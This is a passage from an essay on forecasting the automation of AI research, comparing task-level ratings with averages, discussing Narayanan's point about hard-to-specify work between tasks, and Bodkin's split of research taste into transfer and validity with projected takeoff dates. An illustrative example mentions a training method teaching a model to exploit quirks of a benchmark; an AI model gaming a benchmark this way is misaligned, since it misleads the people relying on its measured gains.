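By September, AI has become better at choosing experiments than at coding, although it hasn't fully automated any of the three tasks. A forecaster tracking only the automated coder and superhuman AI researcher milestones would therefore record no change. Only the rating for choosing experiments has risen, which suggests an improvement specific to that skill. If all three ratings had risen, faster general progress would be a more likely explanation. This difference isn't visible in the average, which rises steadily as it would if AI were improving at all three tasks.

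The average also treats the steps between ratings as equal, though they may not be. If the ratings came with the hours that people still spend on each task, a forecaster could add those up instead. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and suggests using the list to survey how much AI helps with each task and to sort companies' records of how their staff use AI. It also warns that future AI research may not resemble today's. For instance, AIs may not need to write memos summarizing their findings, so that task could stay at a low rating forever without slowing research.

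The opposite error is probably more serious, since a list can leave out work that people do without noticing it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised this about Anthropic's chart of automation levels. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. People would then still be a bottleneck even if AI did 100% of the listed tasks. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and ship new features only moderately faster.

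That precedent is a good reason not to equate the share of tasks automated with a speedup. It is a weaker reason to expect little acceleration in AI research, because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Extra computing power may explain part of the increase. The top level in Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

Cotra's test would detect the work that Narayanan describes, since removing the people would also remove whatever they do between tasks, but it would not identify that work. If a company used both the test and the list, and the AIs got stuck without people despite ratings of 4 or 5 on every item, the list would be missing something important.

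### Splitting research taste

With a more detailed list, a forecaster can give each part its own date or growth rate. Ron Bodkin tried a small version of this, with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, in *AI Takeoff* (November 2026). He starts from the AI Futures Project's newest model and replaces its single measure of research taste with two. *Transfer* is the share of an improvement in a small experiment that remains when researchers repeat it at full scale. *Validity* is how well the numbers that researchers try to improve correspond to what they want, such as a more useful model.

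Suppose a new training method raises a small model's benchmark score by 10 points. If a large model gains only 6 points from the same method, transfer is 60%. If users then find the large model no better than before, validity is poor, perhaps because the method taught the model to exploit quirks of the benchmark.

Bodkin argues that AI will learn transfer much faster than validity, because a full-scale run soon shows whether a transfer choice was right, while validity can take months of real use to judge. In his main scenario, AI's skill at transfer improves by 3 standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the same rate that the AI Futures Project uses for taste as a whole. Its skill at validity improves by only 0.5. With these rates, the model gives a date of February 2029 for top-expert-dominating AI. With both rates at 3, the date is June 2027, close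 to the July 2027 median that he cites from the AI Futures Project.

One assumption therefore lengthens the wait from seven months to 27. The difference would be even larger if research continued at its 2025 pace. At that pace, going from the median researcher's judgment to that of the best in a thousand would take about a year at 3 standard deviations a year, and more than six years at 0.5. The difference is smaller in the model because AI speeds up research, so several years' worth of progress happens in each calendar year.

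Bodkin's distinction is reasonable, and Redwood Research's results on easily checked software support its direction, but the rate of 0.5 doesn't come from any test. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well AI designs small experiments on a fixed problem, which doesn't show whether the results hold at scale or matter to users. If the overall pace is 3 standard deviations a year, and judgment improves at a third to a half of that pace, as Greenblatt's estimate for pretraining suggests, validity would improve by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations a year. Bodkin's main scenario may therefore be too slow and the uniform rate too fast.

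Further splits would require many more guesses. With 60 separate tasks, a forecaster would need 60 starting levels and 60 growth rates, and progress might be linked in any of the 1,770 pairs of tasks. Recording all 60 makes sense because it takes little effort and could reveal something unexpected. In the forecast itself, a split is worth making when someone can measure the parts separately. To measure validity, companies could start by writing down how much they expect each change to improve a model for its users, then check those estimates a few months later.
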